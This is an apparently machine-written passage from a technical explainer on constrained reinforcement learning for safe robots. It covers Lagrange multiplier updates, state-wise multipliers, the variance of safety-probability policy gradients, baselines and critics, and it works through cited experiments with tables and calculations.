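A test with ANYmal-C and five random seeds is more informative about damping. Several runs exceeded the torque limit without the momentum term, whereas the average over the runs met all three limits with it. When Ding and colleagues increased β, the robot still met its limits at up to 20 times the default value but exceeded some of them at higher values. They suggest that although the penalty is meant to reduce oscillation, a very large one can amplify noise and cause oscillation.

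### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives risk the same weight wherever the robot is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this tends to make a robot too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They want the constraint F(x) ≤ 0 to hold from every starting state x, where F(x) could be, for example, the discounted number of future unsafe steps.

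That constraint forbids even one unsafe step, so it is much stricter than a limit on average risk, and no policy in the room could satisfy it. The analysis assumes that the outcome of each action is certain.

A robot has infinitely many possible states, so a neural network has to compute the multiplier λ(x) for any given state x. The usual training method adjusts the network's weights to raise λ(x) wherever the robot breaks the constraint. This method has the same delay as a single multiplier, and the network spreads the resulting errors to other states. For example, raising λ(x) beside a cabinet can also raise it on the open floor nearby. Once the robot learns to avoid the cabinet, the training data include few examples from that area, and the network may no longer output a high λ(x) there.

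Their method, SAC-ALaM, uses soft actor-critic and adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. For the multipliers, it first calculates the value that each λ(x) should have:

λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

It then trains the network to reproduce these targets, as in supervised learning. For example, with λ(x) = 3 and ρ = 10, exceeding the limit by 0.2 gives a target of 5, and staying 0.5 below it gives a target of 0.

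If F counts future unsafe steps, it is never negative, so the target can never fall below the current multiplier, even after the robot has become safe. Other choices of F are negative in safe states, which allows λ(x) to decrease.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions and that the resulting policy is safe and optimal. They report steadier training, better safety and higher return than existing methods. They also find that an earlier augmented Lagrangian method, designed for single multipliers, did little to steady a network of them and often reduced performance.

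### The best update depends on the limit

Spoor and colleagues tested whether any one way of setting the multiplier works best across tasks and limits. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a point robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant robots run as fast as they can under a speed limit.

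The study trained PPO with the 25 fixed multipliers on each of eight tasks. It also compared three methods at two cost limits per task: a fixed multiplier chosen for the limit, the standard gradient update and PID control. With ten seeds per setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

Spoor and colleagues call each task's curve of return against cost a frontier. The slope of the curve shows how restrictive a limit is. In the circling task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. The button task's curve has a fairly even slope. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and steep again after that.

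The slope depends on the units of reward and cost, so it is more useful for comparing limits within a task than for comparing tasks. A steep slope doesn't mean the task is hard to learn.

The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training, with the stricter limit first in each pair. The last column names the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

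| Task | Limits | Fixed λ | Gradient update | PID | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 / 25 | 3.9 / 4.8 | 9.6 / 19.9 | 4.1 / 23.4 | Fixed / PID |
| Goal | 10 / 25 | 8.5 / 25.5 | 9.1 / 25.5 | 27.5 / 30.8 | Gradient / none |
| Button | 10 / 25 | 11.4 / 14.1 | 7.8 / 26.7 | 15.6 / 24.9 | Gradient / PID |
| Push | 10 / 25 | 11.9 / 28.1 | 8.9 / 25.4 | 10.7 / 20.4 | Gradient / PID |
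| Hopper | 25 / 400 | 6.3 / 429 | 24.5 / 358 | 26.6 / 347 | Gradient / PID |
| Walker2d | 25 / 400 | 3.0 / 410 | 22.6 / 382 | 29.8 / 418 | Gradient / gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 / 400 | 4.8 / 284 | 22.3 / 315 | 16.8 / 387 | PID / fixed |
| Ant | 25 / 400 | 0.5 / 506 | 27.8 / 323 | 18.6 / 377 | PID / gradient |

No method was consistently best. The gradient update was best in seven of the 16 comparisons, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. The gradient update met the limit 12 times, and the other two methods met it nine times each. The best method changed with the limit on every task except Walker2d. On the point robot's tasks, the gradient update was best in three of the four comparisons at a limit of 10, and PID was best in three of the four at 25.

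On the goal task, all three methods exceeded the limit of 25 on average, with costs of 25.48 for the fixed multiplier, 25.52 for the gradient update and 30.84 for PID. Given the variation between seeds, the fixed multiplier's excess is too small to count as a clear failure. PID's cost was well over the limit, and it was almost as high (27.47) when the limit was 10.

The limit may have had so little effect under PID because the gains were small. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge that other settings could behave differently. By their formulas, a violation of 10 raises the gradient-updated multiplier by 0.35 at every update. Under PID, where λ starts at 1, the same violation adds 0.001 to the integral part at each update, and the proportional term contributes only another 0.001.

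Such a small proportional term provides almost no damping. Stooke and colleagues used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, and the PID baseline in the ADRC experiments used 0.1. Spoor and colleagues' comparison is therefore closer to a test of a fast multiplier against a slow one. It shows that PID can miss a limit badly when its gains are unsuitable, but it doesn't contradict the earlier evidence that a well-tuned proportional term reduces oscillation.

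The shape of the frontiers may be one reason why the same gains might suit one limit and not another. Where a frontier is nearly straight, a small change in λ can move the best policy across a wide range of costs, so each multiplier update has a larger effect. The same change hardly affects the cost where the frontier bends sharply. Spoor and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They recommend evaluating each method at several limits, in both steep and flat parts of the frontier. For the circling task, they suggest limits of 20 and 150. Their own comparison used 10 and 25, which are both close to or inside the steep part. In early results, soft actor-critic produced differently shaped frontiers, so suitable limits may also depend on the learning algorithm.

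The newer methods' results cover too few limits to show that their advantage is general. The ADRC experiments used a limit of 25 throughout, but the best method can change with the limit. In Spoor and colleagues' data for the point robot, PID was usually the best choice at 25, while the results at 10 favoured the gradient update. Ding and colleagues varied the limits for ANYmal-C, but compared only two versions of their own method. The version with momentum was more reliable in most cases, although both sometimes failed when the limits were extremely strict.

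Engineers also have to consider how much individual runs vary. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the gradient update had an average cost of 315, but the standard deviation across seeds was 191, so some of the ten runs very likely ended above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need. This would make a violation less likely but would reduce return most where the frontier is steep.

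## Why are unbiased estimates of risk so noisy?

The calculations for the room have mostly used the robot's exact risk. A training program has to estimate the risk from the crossings it has run, along with the direction in which to change the policy. The simplest estimates are unbiased, so they are right on average, but any single one can be far from the true value.

### The gradient of the safety probability

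Let G be 1 if the robot stays in the safe set at every step of an episode and 0 otherwise. The whole-episode safety probability is the average of G. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed how it changes with the policy's weights:

∇P(safe at all steps) = E[ G × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The sum runs over all the actions in the episode, and each of its terms is called a score.

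The formula takes a few steps to derive:

1. Write the safety probability as a sum over all possible episodes τ, P(safe) = Σ P(τ)G(τ). Whether a given episode is safe depends on the states in it, so only P(τ) changes with the weights.
2. By the chain rule, ∇P(τ) = P(τ) ∇ log P(τ).
3. P(τ) is the probability of the starting state, multiplied by the probability of each action and of each resulting movement. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which only the action terms depend on the weights.
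4. The gradient is therefore Σ P(τ)G(τ) Σ ∇ log π, which is the expectation in the formula.

This is the ordinary policy gradient with G in place of the return. Chen and colleagues give a longer derivation, in which they separate the effect of the first action from the effect of the weights on all later steps, then repeat the split until the last step. They acknowledge that the proof resembles those of earlier policy-gradient theorems. They say earlier work on this kind of constraint had replaced the safety probability with a lower bound or approximated its gradient.

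To use the formula, a program can run one episode and compute G × Σ ∇ log π. Chen and colleagues (2023) call this estimate SPG-REINFORCE, after "safe policy gradient" and REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It is unbiased because its average over episodes equals the expectation above.

### Unsafe episodes contribute nothing

If any step in an episode is unsafe, G is 0 and so is the whole estimate. A robot with an independent 5% chance of failing at each of 20 steps completes only 36% of its episodes safely (0.95²⁰). The other 64% produce no safety update to the policy. With 200 steps, only about one episode in 28,500 would contribute.

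A collision therefore never directly makes the action that caused it less probable. The program reinforces every action in the safe episodes, and risky actions become less probable only because they appear in fewer of them. An ordinary policy gradient can weight each action by only the rewards that come after it, but here, as Chen and colleagues point out, each action's weight depends on the safety of the whole episode.

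Chen and colleagues tested the 2022 formula on a simulated point robot that had 20 steps to cross a square containing five round obstacles. With a fixed weight of 6 on safety, the robot learned a safe path in 40,000 episodes. When they varied the weight from 0.5 to 14, the worst case took 2,000,000 episodes and a smaller step size. If the simulation's time step of 0.05 is in seconds, those episodes amount to 23 days of continuous driving, not counting the time to return the robot to the start. Chen and colleagues say that the zero estimates slow convergence, but the experiment didn't measure how much of the training time was due to noise.

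### How many crossings the room needs

Suppose the robot in the room picks each route with probability one half, and a single weight θ controls that probability. The score is 0.5 for the short route and −0.5 for the long one. One crossing has three possible results.

| Result | Probability | Estimate of the safety gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, safe | 0.450 | 0.5 |
| Long route, safe | 0.495 | −0.5 |
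| Collision on either route | 0.055 | 0 |

The average is 0.225 − 0.2475 = −0.0225, which is the true gradient. It is negative because raising θ makes the short route more likely and the robot less safe. But no single estimate is close to this value. The variance is 0.25 × 0.945 − 0.0225² ≈ 0.236, so the standard deviation is 0.486, more than 21 times the size of the gradient.

Averaging N crossings divides the standard deviation of the estimate by √N. Reducing it to 10% of the true gradient takes about 46,600 crossings. The reward gradient at the same policy is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 7.5, so estimating it to the same relative accuracy takes 900 crossings.

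In 1,000 crossings, the robot will on average complete the short route safely 450 times and the long route safely 495 times. The program's only evidence that the short route is riskier is the difference of 45 between these counts. That difference has a standard deviation of about 31, mostly because the robot picks one route more often than the other by chance. About 7% of the time, the difference has the wrong sign, and the program rates the short route as safer.

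Training doesn't need risk estimates accurate to within 10% at every update. If the steps are small, many of the errors cancel over a long run, but the policy changes slowly, so the robot still needs many crossings.

More decisions add more noise. Suppose θ also controls 19 other choices along the way, such as whether to blink a light, each made with the same probability of one half. These choices have no effect on collisions, so the true gradient is still −0.0225, but their scores are still part of the sum and multiply the variance by 20. Reaching 10% accuracy would now take about 933,000 crossings. The weights of a neural network typically affect many actions, so some noise of this kind is hard to avoid.

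### A high multiplier amplifies the noise

The policy update combines the reward gradient with λ times the risk gradient. If g_R and g_C are the two estimates from one episode, the variance of the combination is:

Var(g_R − λg_C) = Var(g_R) + λ²Var(g_C) − 2λCov(g_R, g_C)

For SPG-REINFORCE, g_C is the negative of the estimate in the table, because the risk of a collision is one minus the safety probability. At λ* ≈ 111.1, the average of the safety term has a magnitude of 2.5 and exactly offsets the reward gradient. Its standard deviation is 54, about seven times that of the reward term.

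The covariance between the two estimates is about 3.5 here, which reduces the total noise a little.

| λ | True combined gradient | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 17.1 |
| 111.1 | 0 | 46.7 |
| 200 | −2.0 | 89.8 |

The noise is most troublesome near λ*, where the true gradient is close to zero. If λ is 10% too high, the gradient is only −0.25, while the estimate from a single crossing has a standard deviation of 52. It takes about 174,000 crossings to bring the standard deviation of the average down to half the size of the gradient.

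A large λ is a problem when λ times the noise in g_C is large compared with the noise in g_R. The size of λ alone isn't enough to judge this, because rescaling the reward changes λ* and the reward noise by the same factor.

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an upper bound that grows in the same way, for training in which the program draws the policy's weights at random for each episode. The bound is proportional to (1 + λ)²/(Nσ²), where N is the number of episodes in a batch and σ is the amount of randomness. With several constraints, λ is the sum of their multipliers.

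Raising λ from 10 to 100 increases this bound by a factor of 84. Halving σ quadruples it, which is awkward for a designer who wants the final policy to act predictably. The true variance can be well below the bound, but the room example shows that it can grow as λ².

### One collision moves the multiplier a long way

The multiplier's own update needs an estimate of the risk, which is noisy as well. Chen and colleagues update λ after every episode, using only whether that episode was safe:

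λ ← max(0, λ − η_λ(G − (1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.05, a safe episode lowers λ by 0.05η_λ and an unsafe one raises it by 0.95η_λ. If exactly 5% of episodes are unsafe, these changes average to zero, so the update is unbiased, but it is noisy because a single unsafe episode raises λ as much as 19 safe ones lower it.

In the earlier room example, which used η_λ = 200 and the exact risk, λ stayed close to 111. With one-episode estimates and the same step size, a single collision would take λ from 111 to 301. The robot would then need 19 safe crossings to bring λ back to 111.

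Small violations are hard to detect this way. If the true risk is 0.06, λ rises by an average of 0.01η_λ per episode, but each change has a standard deviation of 0.24η_λ. After 100 episodes, the expected rise is η_λ, with a standard deviation of 2.4η_λ. The expected rise takes about 2,260 episodes to reach twice the standard deviation.

Larger batches help, but the noise can still interfere with the damping terms in a PID controller. If the program estimates the collision probability from 100 crossings and the true value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.022. A proportional gain of 400, as in the earlier PID example, turns this into random changes in λ of about 8.7, more than twice the response to a real violation of 0.01. A derivative term compares two noisy batches, so with the same gain its random changes are even larger, about 12.

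The usual remedy is a small step size, which averages the noise over many episodes but makes λ slow to reach a useful value. On a navigation task with a required safety probability of 0.95, Chen and colleagues used η_λ = 0.002, started λ at 0 and trained for 250,000 episodes. With SPG-REINFORCE, λ settled at about 20. Only unsafe episodes raise λ, each by 0.0019, so an average run must have included at least 10,500 of these episodes, which do little harm in a simulator.

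The total is also limited from above, because λ accumulates past violations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses this to prove that, even with noisy updates, the average cost over training exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to the rise in λ divided by the number of updates. If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the long-run average cost meets the limit.

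In Chen and colleagues' run, a rise of 20 over 250,000 episodes allows an average excess of 20/(0.002 × 250,000) = 0.04. Therefore, at most 9% of episodes (22,500) were unsafe. The guarantee doesn't limit violations within any shorter period, and it doesn't prove that the policy converges.

The multiplier method also depends on the policy being able to respond. The 2026 paper describes a one-step problem in which the multiplier λ correctly uses the measured cost, but the policy learns from a cost predictor that misses an unsafe action. The policy has no gradient leading away from that action, so it stays unsafe while λ grows without limit.

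Chen and colleagues also prove how close the best λ found in k updates comes to minimising the dual function. If the policy is within ε of the best one for the current λ at every update, the expected error is at most:

(λ₀ − λ*)²/(2η_λk) + η_λ(1 − δ)²/2 + ε

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second doesn't, because each new episode perturbs λ by an amount that depends on η_λ. In the room, with η_λ = 200, the second term is 90, much more than the difference of 10 between the two routes' returns.

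Reducing each of the first two terms to 0.1 would take a step size of η_λ ≈ 0.22 and about 279,000 updates. Halving both terms again would take half the step size and four times as many updates. These figures are pessimistic because the proof assumes that every episode changes λ by the largest possible amount. When the risk is near the limit, the average squared change is about 19 times smaller than the proof assumes.

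### Rarer failures need more episodes

In the room example, the gradient becomes harder to estimate as the robot gets safer. Suppose both routes become ten times safer, with collision probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. The true safety gradient shrinks by a factor of ten, to −0.00225. The standard deviation of SPG-REINFORCE hardly changes, because almost every crossing is still safe and still contributes 0.5 or −0.5. The number of crossings needed therefore rises about a hundredfold.

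The program can get a less noisy estimate by recording failures. The safety and failure probabilities add up to one, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and the program can use −(1 − G) in place of G. This is the same as subtracting a baseline of 1, a standard way to reduce noise. Only collisions then contribute to the estimate. The table shows how many crossings each version needs for an accuracy of 10%.

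| Collision probability, short / long | Using safe crossings | Using collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 / 0.01 | 46,600 | 2,600 |
| 0.01 / 0.001 | 4.9 million | 27,000 |
| 0.001 / 0.0001 | 494 million | 272,000 |

Even the better version needs ten times as many crossings to keep the same relative error when collisions become ten times rarer. The absolute error shrinks as collisions become rarer, which can make the estimate look more reliable than it is. But training depends on the difference in risk between the routes, which shrinks faster than the error.

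Tangri and Calliess, in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive a general version of this result. They use the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of its true value. If only a share q of episodes makes a non-zero contribution to the gradient, then for N independent episodes:

relative variance ≥ (1 − q)/(qN)

For an estimate based on failures, q is the failure probability. The bound does not depend on the details of the policy or the task. At q = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains one failure on average, and the standard deviation of the gradient estimate is at least about as large as the gradient.

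Conditional value at risk has the same difficulty, because it discards most of the data by design. Its gradient is:

∇CVaR_α = (1/α) E[ max(0, C − v) × Σ ∇ log π ]

Here C is the cost of an episode, and v is the value at risk. Any episode with a cost below v contributes zero. Each remaining episode gets a weight of 1/α (20 for α = 0.05), which keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it noisier.

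Since q = α, the relative error (the square root of the relative variance) with 1,000 episodes is at least 14% for α = 0.05, 31% for α = 0.01 and 100% for α = 0.001. A designer who chooses a smaller α to guard against more extreme episodes therefore needs more data, roughly in proportion to 1/α.

The CVaR can be much easier to estimate than its gradient. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost in the worst fraction α is only α/2 above the cut-off. As α shrinks, the cut-off makes up almost all of the CVaR, and if the limit is a fixed distance from the CVaR, the relative error in estimating that distance goes to zero. The gradient has no such constant part, so its estimate stays noisy. A program could therefore detect quite accurately that a policy is over its limit but have little information about how to improve it.

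### Measurements during training

Tangri and Calliess also measured relative variance in a simulation where an agent crossed a four-by-four frozen lake and incurred a cost of 1 for every visit to an icy tile. They limited the probability that the total cost would exceed a set amount, and gradually lowered the permitted probability. Over 30 random seeds, the relative variance grew for estimates of both the constraint's value and its gradient, whether they were based on failures or on CVaR.

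A third type of estimate, based on the mean and variance of the cost, stayed about equally accurate. It uses every episode with any cost, which helps when costs are common, as with energy use or time spent near an obstacle. In the room, where a collision is the only cost, it would use no more episodes than the failure-based estimate.

The gradient measurements suggest that a critic doesn't remove the extra noise caused by rare failures. They don't give the variance of the raw estimators, because they used critics, which reduce noise. The lake is also tiny, and a robot with many joints could behave differently.

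In the same paper, a point robot had to navigate around hazards with a limit of 0.02 on its failure probability. During the second half of training, the standard deviation of that probability was 0.031 with failure-based estimates, which is larger than the limit. It was 0.012 with CVaR and 0.006 with the mean and variance.

Noisy estimates may explain only part of this. The method based on the mean and variance was also more cautious, with an average failure probability of 0.011 compared with 0.060 for the failure-based method, and a probability close to zero has less room to vary. On a four-legged robot with a battery budget, the failure-based method varied less than the CVaR method (0.004 compared with 0.017), but on the other task the CVaR method varied less.

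*SB-TRPO* (2025) gives less direct evidence. In theory, its method improves both reward and cost whenever its steps are small enough. In practice, some updates for a simulated swimmer did not immediately reduce the cost, and a car that had reached almost zero cost sometimes temporarily became unsafe again. The paper attributes these lapses to limited samples, approximations in the update and sparse costs, but does not measure how much each contributed. In its navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses.

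## What reduces the noise, and what bias does it bring?

### Subtracting a baseline

In the room, using G − 1 in place of G cuts the standard deviation of the safety-gradient estimate from 0.486 to 0.115. The average stays at −0.0225, because the average score is zero. This holds for any policy. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so changing the weights cannot change their sum:

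E[∇ log π(a | s)] = Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

A program can therefore subtract any number that does not depend on the action. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues show in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023) that constant and state-dependent baselines also add no bias for a broad family of risk-sensitive objectives.

A natural baseline is the average safety probability in the current state, which is 0.945 here. It gives a standard deviation of 0.112, only slightly lower than with a baseline of 1. Most of the remaining noise comes from chance, because the same route is usually safe but sometimes ends in a collision. A critic can remove this noise by replacing G with the probability of a safe crossing on the chosen route, which is 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the route.

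| What multiplies the score | Standard deviation | Crossings for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.486 | 46,600 |
| G − 1 | 0.115 | 2,600 |
| G − 0.945 | 0.112 | 2,500 |
| Exact critic | 0.473 | 44,100 |
| Exact critic − 0.945 | 0 | 1 |

An exact critic alone does little to reduce the noise because both its predictions are close to 1, so the estimate still jumps between 0.45 and −0.495. Subtracting the baseline gives −0.045 × 0.5 for the short route and 0.045 × (−0.5) for the long route. Both equal −0.0225, the true gradient.

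The noise is exactly zero only because the robot picks each route half the time. If it takes the short route on four of every nine crossings, the standard deviation is 0.005, and five crossings are enough for 10% accuracy. The combination also removes the noise from choices that don't affect safety, such as blinking a light, because the critic predicts the same probability whichever option the robot picks.

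### Predicting the rest of the episode

A real program has to learn its critic from data. Chen and colleagues (2023) put a learned prediction into the safety gradient and call the result SPG-Actor-Critic:

Σ G_t^c × P(safe from step t + 1 to the end | s_t, a_t) × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here G_t^c is 1 if the robot has been safe up to and including step t, and 0 otherwise. If the robot hits an obstacle on step 15, its earlier actions still contribute to the update, each weighted by the predicted probability of staying safe. With SPG-REINFORCE, the whole episode would contribute nothing.

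The formula has no baseline, so most of the noise from irrelevant choices remains. In the room with 19 extra choices, an exact critic lowers the standard deviation only from 2.17 to 2.11.

Chen and colleagues claim in Theorem 3 that the new estimate has lower variance, but they compare only the factors that multiply the scores, ∇ log π. They concede that leaving out the scores makes the claim about the full gradient "merely an intuition".

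Even an exact critic can increase the noise. Suppose the robot chooses left or right twice, each with probability one half, and a single weight controls both choices. The episode is safe only if the two choices differ. The two scores cancel in every safe episode, so SPG-REINFORCE always gives zero, which is the true gradient. SPG-Actor-Critic with an exact critic gives 0.25 or −0.25, because it weights the first choice by 0.5 and the second by 0 or 1. The example is contrived, but it shows that SPG-Actor-Critic is not always less noisy than SPG-REINFORCE.

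A wrong prediction also brings bias. If the critic predicts 0.95 for the short route's safety when the true value is 0.90, the average estimate is −0.01, less than half the true gradient. If it predicts 0.995, the average is +0.00125, which pushes the robot towards the dangerous route. Averaging over more crossings reduces the noise but not this bias. An error that is the same for both routes adds no bias, because it acts like a baseline.

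The multiplier can correct some of these errors. If the critic predicts 0.95 and 0.99, the two routes appear to tie at λ = 250 instead of 111.1. Chen and colleagues update λ from the measured safety of each episode, so λ would keep rising until the penalty was large enough. But if the critic ranks the routes the wrong way round, raising λ pushes the policy further toward the less safe route.

### A critic that may ignore the action

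For a simulated point robot, Chen and colleagues built the critic by hand:

P̂ = sigmoid(H₁(d_min − H₂))

The variable d_min is the distance from the robot to the edge of the nearest obstacle, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training uses least squares to fit H₁ and H₂ to whether the rest of each episode was safe.

As written, the formula contains the robot's position but not its action. If the program measures d_min before the robot moves, the prediction is the same for every action, and so is G_t^c. Their product is then another baseline, and it averages exactly zero when multiplied by the score. The safety term therefore adds noise to the policy update but no information about which action is safer.

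The program might instead measure the distance after the move, which would make the prediction depend on the action. This seems more likely, because training did reach the required safety level. Even then, the critic does not account for how many steps remain or where the robot is heading, so some bias is almost certain.

### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues trained the point robot to reach a goal among five obstacles, with five runs of 250,000 episodes for each estimate. Both versions reached a return of about −2 per step and a safety probability near the required 0.95. SPG-Actor-Critic reached these levels faster, and its safety and multiplier varied less between runs. This supports the variance claim only indirectly, because the experiment compared whole training runs and not the gradient estimates.

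The multiplier λ settled at about 20 with SPG-REINFORCE and about 10 with SPG-Actor-Critic. At a solution, λ balances the reward gradient against the safety gradient, so two unbiased estimates that lead to the same policy should also lead to the same λ. Chen and colleagues report the difference without explaining it. A biased critic could be the cause. If it overestimates the effect of actions on safety by a factor of two, half the multiplier is enough to balance the reward gradient.

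The two versions may also have found different policies, or λ may have carried over violations from early training. By the earlier calculation, a multiplier of 10 allows at most 17,500 unsafe training episodes, compared with 22,500 for a multiplier of 20. Whatever the reason, at least one of the two values is a poor measure of the return gained by loosening the limit.

The lunar lander gives a cleaner comparison of the two estimates, with a target of 95% safe descents. Chen and colleagues trained each method ten times.

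| Method | Descents safe throughout |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative limit | 89.0% |
| Whole-episode limit, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Whole-episode limit, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

The last two rows use the same limit and the same primal-dual method, so the two-percentage-point difference comes from the estimate or from chance. SPG-Actor-Critic also varied least between runs, and its return was close to the unconstrained lander's. It was the only method whose average met the target, though by just 0.3 points.

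Chen and colleagues compared SPG-Actor-Critic with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience, on two Safety Gym tasks in which a point robot or a car drives to goals among hazards. DDPG-Lagrangian adds a multiplier and a cumulative limit to DDPG. They trained each method ten times and tested each policy for five episodes.

| Method | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety | Car: return | Car: safety |
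|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00% | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94% |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43% | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81% |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34% | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02% |

SPG-Actor-Critic beat DDPG-Lagrangian on both return and safety. For the point robot, the difference in return was small compared with the variation, but for the car it was large.

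On the car, DDPG's safety percentages average 79.88 with a standard deviation of 39.94, which is possible only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 100. About a fifth of DDPG's results must have been near 0. For DDPG-Lagrangian it was about a tenth, which could be a single failed training run out of ten. The safety column probably measures something finer than whole episodes, such as the share of safe steps, because the share of 50 test episodes that were safe throughout would always average to a multiple of 2%, and these averages are not multiples of 2%.

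Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to constraining safety over the whole episode instead of cumulative cost. The learning algorithms also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much each difference contributed.

### Larger batches and reused episodes

Averaging over a larger batch reduces noise without adding bias, but the robot has to drive more for each update. Markowitz and colleagues used batches of 30 full episodes. In the room, 30 crossings with the G − 1 estimate would leave a standard deviation of 0.021, almost as large as the gradient.

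Batch size also affects bias for risk measures that depend on how an episode ranks among the others, such as CVaR. The program must estimate each rank from the batch, so Markowitz and colleagues' estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value only as the batch grows.

A program can also reuse episodes collected under an old policy. Importance sampling multiplies each episode's contribution to the estimate by the ratio of the episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. This keeps the estimate unbiased, provided the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

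Each episode's weight is the product of its ratios, which makes it noisy. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.6. Each decision then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. With 20 such decisions per episode, 1,000 old episodes give roughly as much information as 456 new ones, and with 200 decisions they give less than one new episode would.

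In a simulator, importance sampling can also make rare failures more common. Suppose the collision probabilities are 0.001 on the short route and 0.0001 on the long one. Even the collision-based estimate would then need 272,000 crossings for 10% accuracy. If the simulator makes collisions a hundred times more likely and the program gives each one a weight of 0.01, about 2,600 crossings are enough. The engineer has to know exactly how much the change raised the probability of each collision, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

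A common compromise is to clip the ratio of new to old action probabilities, as PPO does. Markowitz and colleagues use a variant of this clipping to make several policy updates from one batch. They note that such measures, like discounting and training a critic on its own predictions, may bias the gradient but usually allow learning from less data.

Large policy changes cause errors even without reweighting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) uses the gradient of the constrained cost to predict how an update will change that cost, and finds that the error grows with the size of the update. In the room, the gradient at p = 0.5 predicts a risk of 0.0325 after lowering the weight θ by 1, close to the true 0.0342. After lowering θ by 3, it predicts −0.0125, which is impossible for a probability. Limiting the size of each update keeps this error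 small.

### Computing risk from a learned model

A program that predicts how the robot moves can calculate the risk of a collision without having to observe one. Charvet, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2021), in *Learning Robust Controllers via Probabilistic Model-Based Policy Search*, learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best guess of the next state and a range of likely ones. The program predicts a distribution of positions for each later step and adds up the probabilities of being in a hazardous region. A multiplier keeps this total below its limit.

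This removes the random variation between individual episodes, but errors in the model bias the result. The program also approximates each predicted distribution with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance, which can make the small probabilities that matter most for safety inaccurate.

Charvet and colleagues made the predictions more cautious by setting a minimum noise level in the model. They trained controllers for a simulated pendulum without disturbances, then tested them with noisy observations and altered physics. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the number of constraint violations, with ten training seeds per setting.

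| Disturbance in the test | Safety constraint, no noise minimum | Safety constraint, minimum of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 ± 78 | 7 ± 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 ± 12 | 7 ± 1 |
| 0.15 | 14 ± 10 | 11 ± 3 |
| 0.2 | 25 ± 10 | 24 ± 3 |

The minimum prevented the occasional very bad result but hardly changed the typical one. Violations more than tripled at 0.2, so it did not protect the controller against large disturbances. In theory, a higher minimum covers larger changes. But the program feeds each prediction into the next, so the extra noise builds up until the predicted paths are too uncertain to be useful.

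### Critics that underestimate cost

Even when a cost critic's errors average zero, a policy that relies on it can end up with costs that are too high. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently and equally likely to be 4 or 6. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 4 three times out of four. The lower estimate averages 4.5, so the critic underestimates the chosen action's cost by 0.5 on average. The error spreads to earlier states when the critic uses that estimate to predict their costs.

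Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that critic errors are worse for cost than for reward. A reward critic can be badly wrong and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a multiplier update compares the predicted cost with a fixed limit. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and the prediction is slightly below it, λ falls when it should rise. Updating λ from measured outcomes, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids this particular error.

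Off-policy methods, which learn from experience collected by older policies, are especially vulnerable because the critic has less data about what the current policy does. Wu and colleagues tested soft actor-critic with a standard Lagrange multiplier and compared the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the robot did not keep well to its cost limit.

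Their remedy is to train several critics from different starting weights and use the critics' mean prediction plus k standard deviations. If four critics predict collision probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, k = 0.5 gives 0.047, which is within the limit of 0.05. Raising k to 2 gives 0.068, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises.

The choice of k therefore trades one bias for another. With k = 0, violations increased and the final policy exceeded its limit on two of the tasks. Large values of k reduced cost but could also reduce reward. Wu and colleagues added an augmented Lagrangian, which kept the policy steadier and so gave the critics more data about the same behaviour. As a result, the critics' predictions gradually converged and the safety margin shrank.

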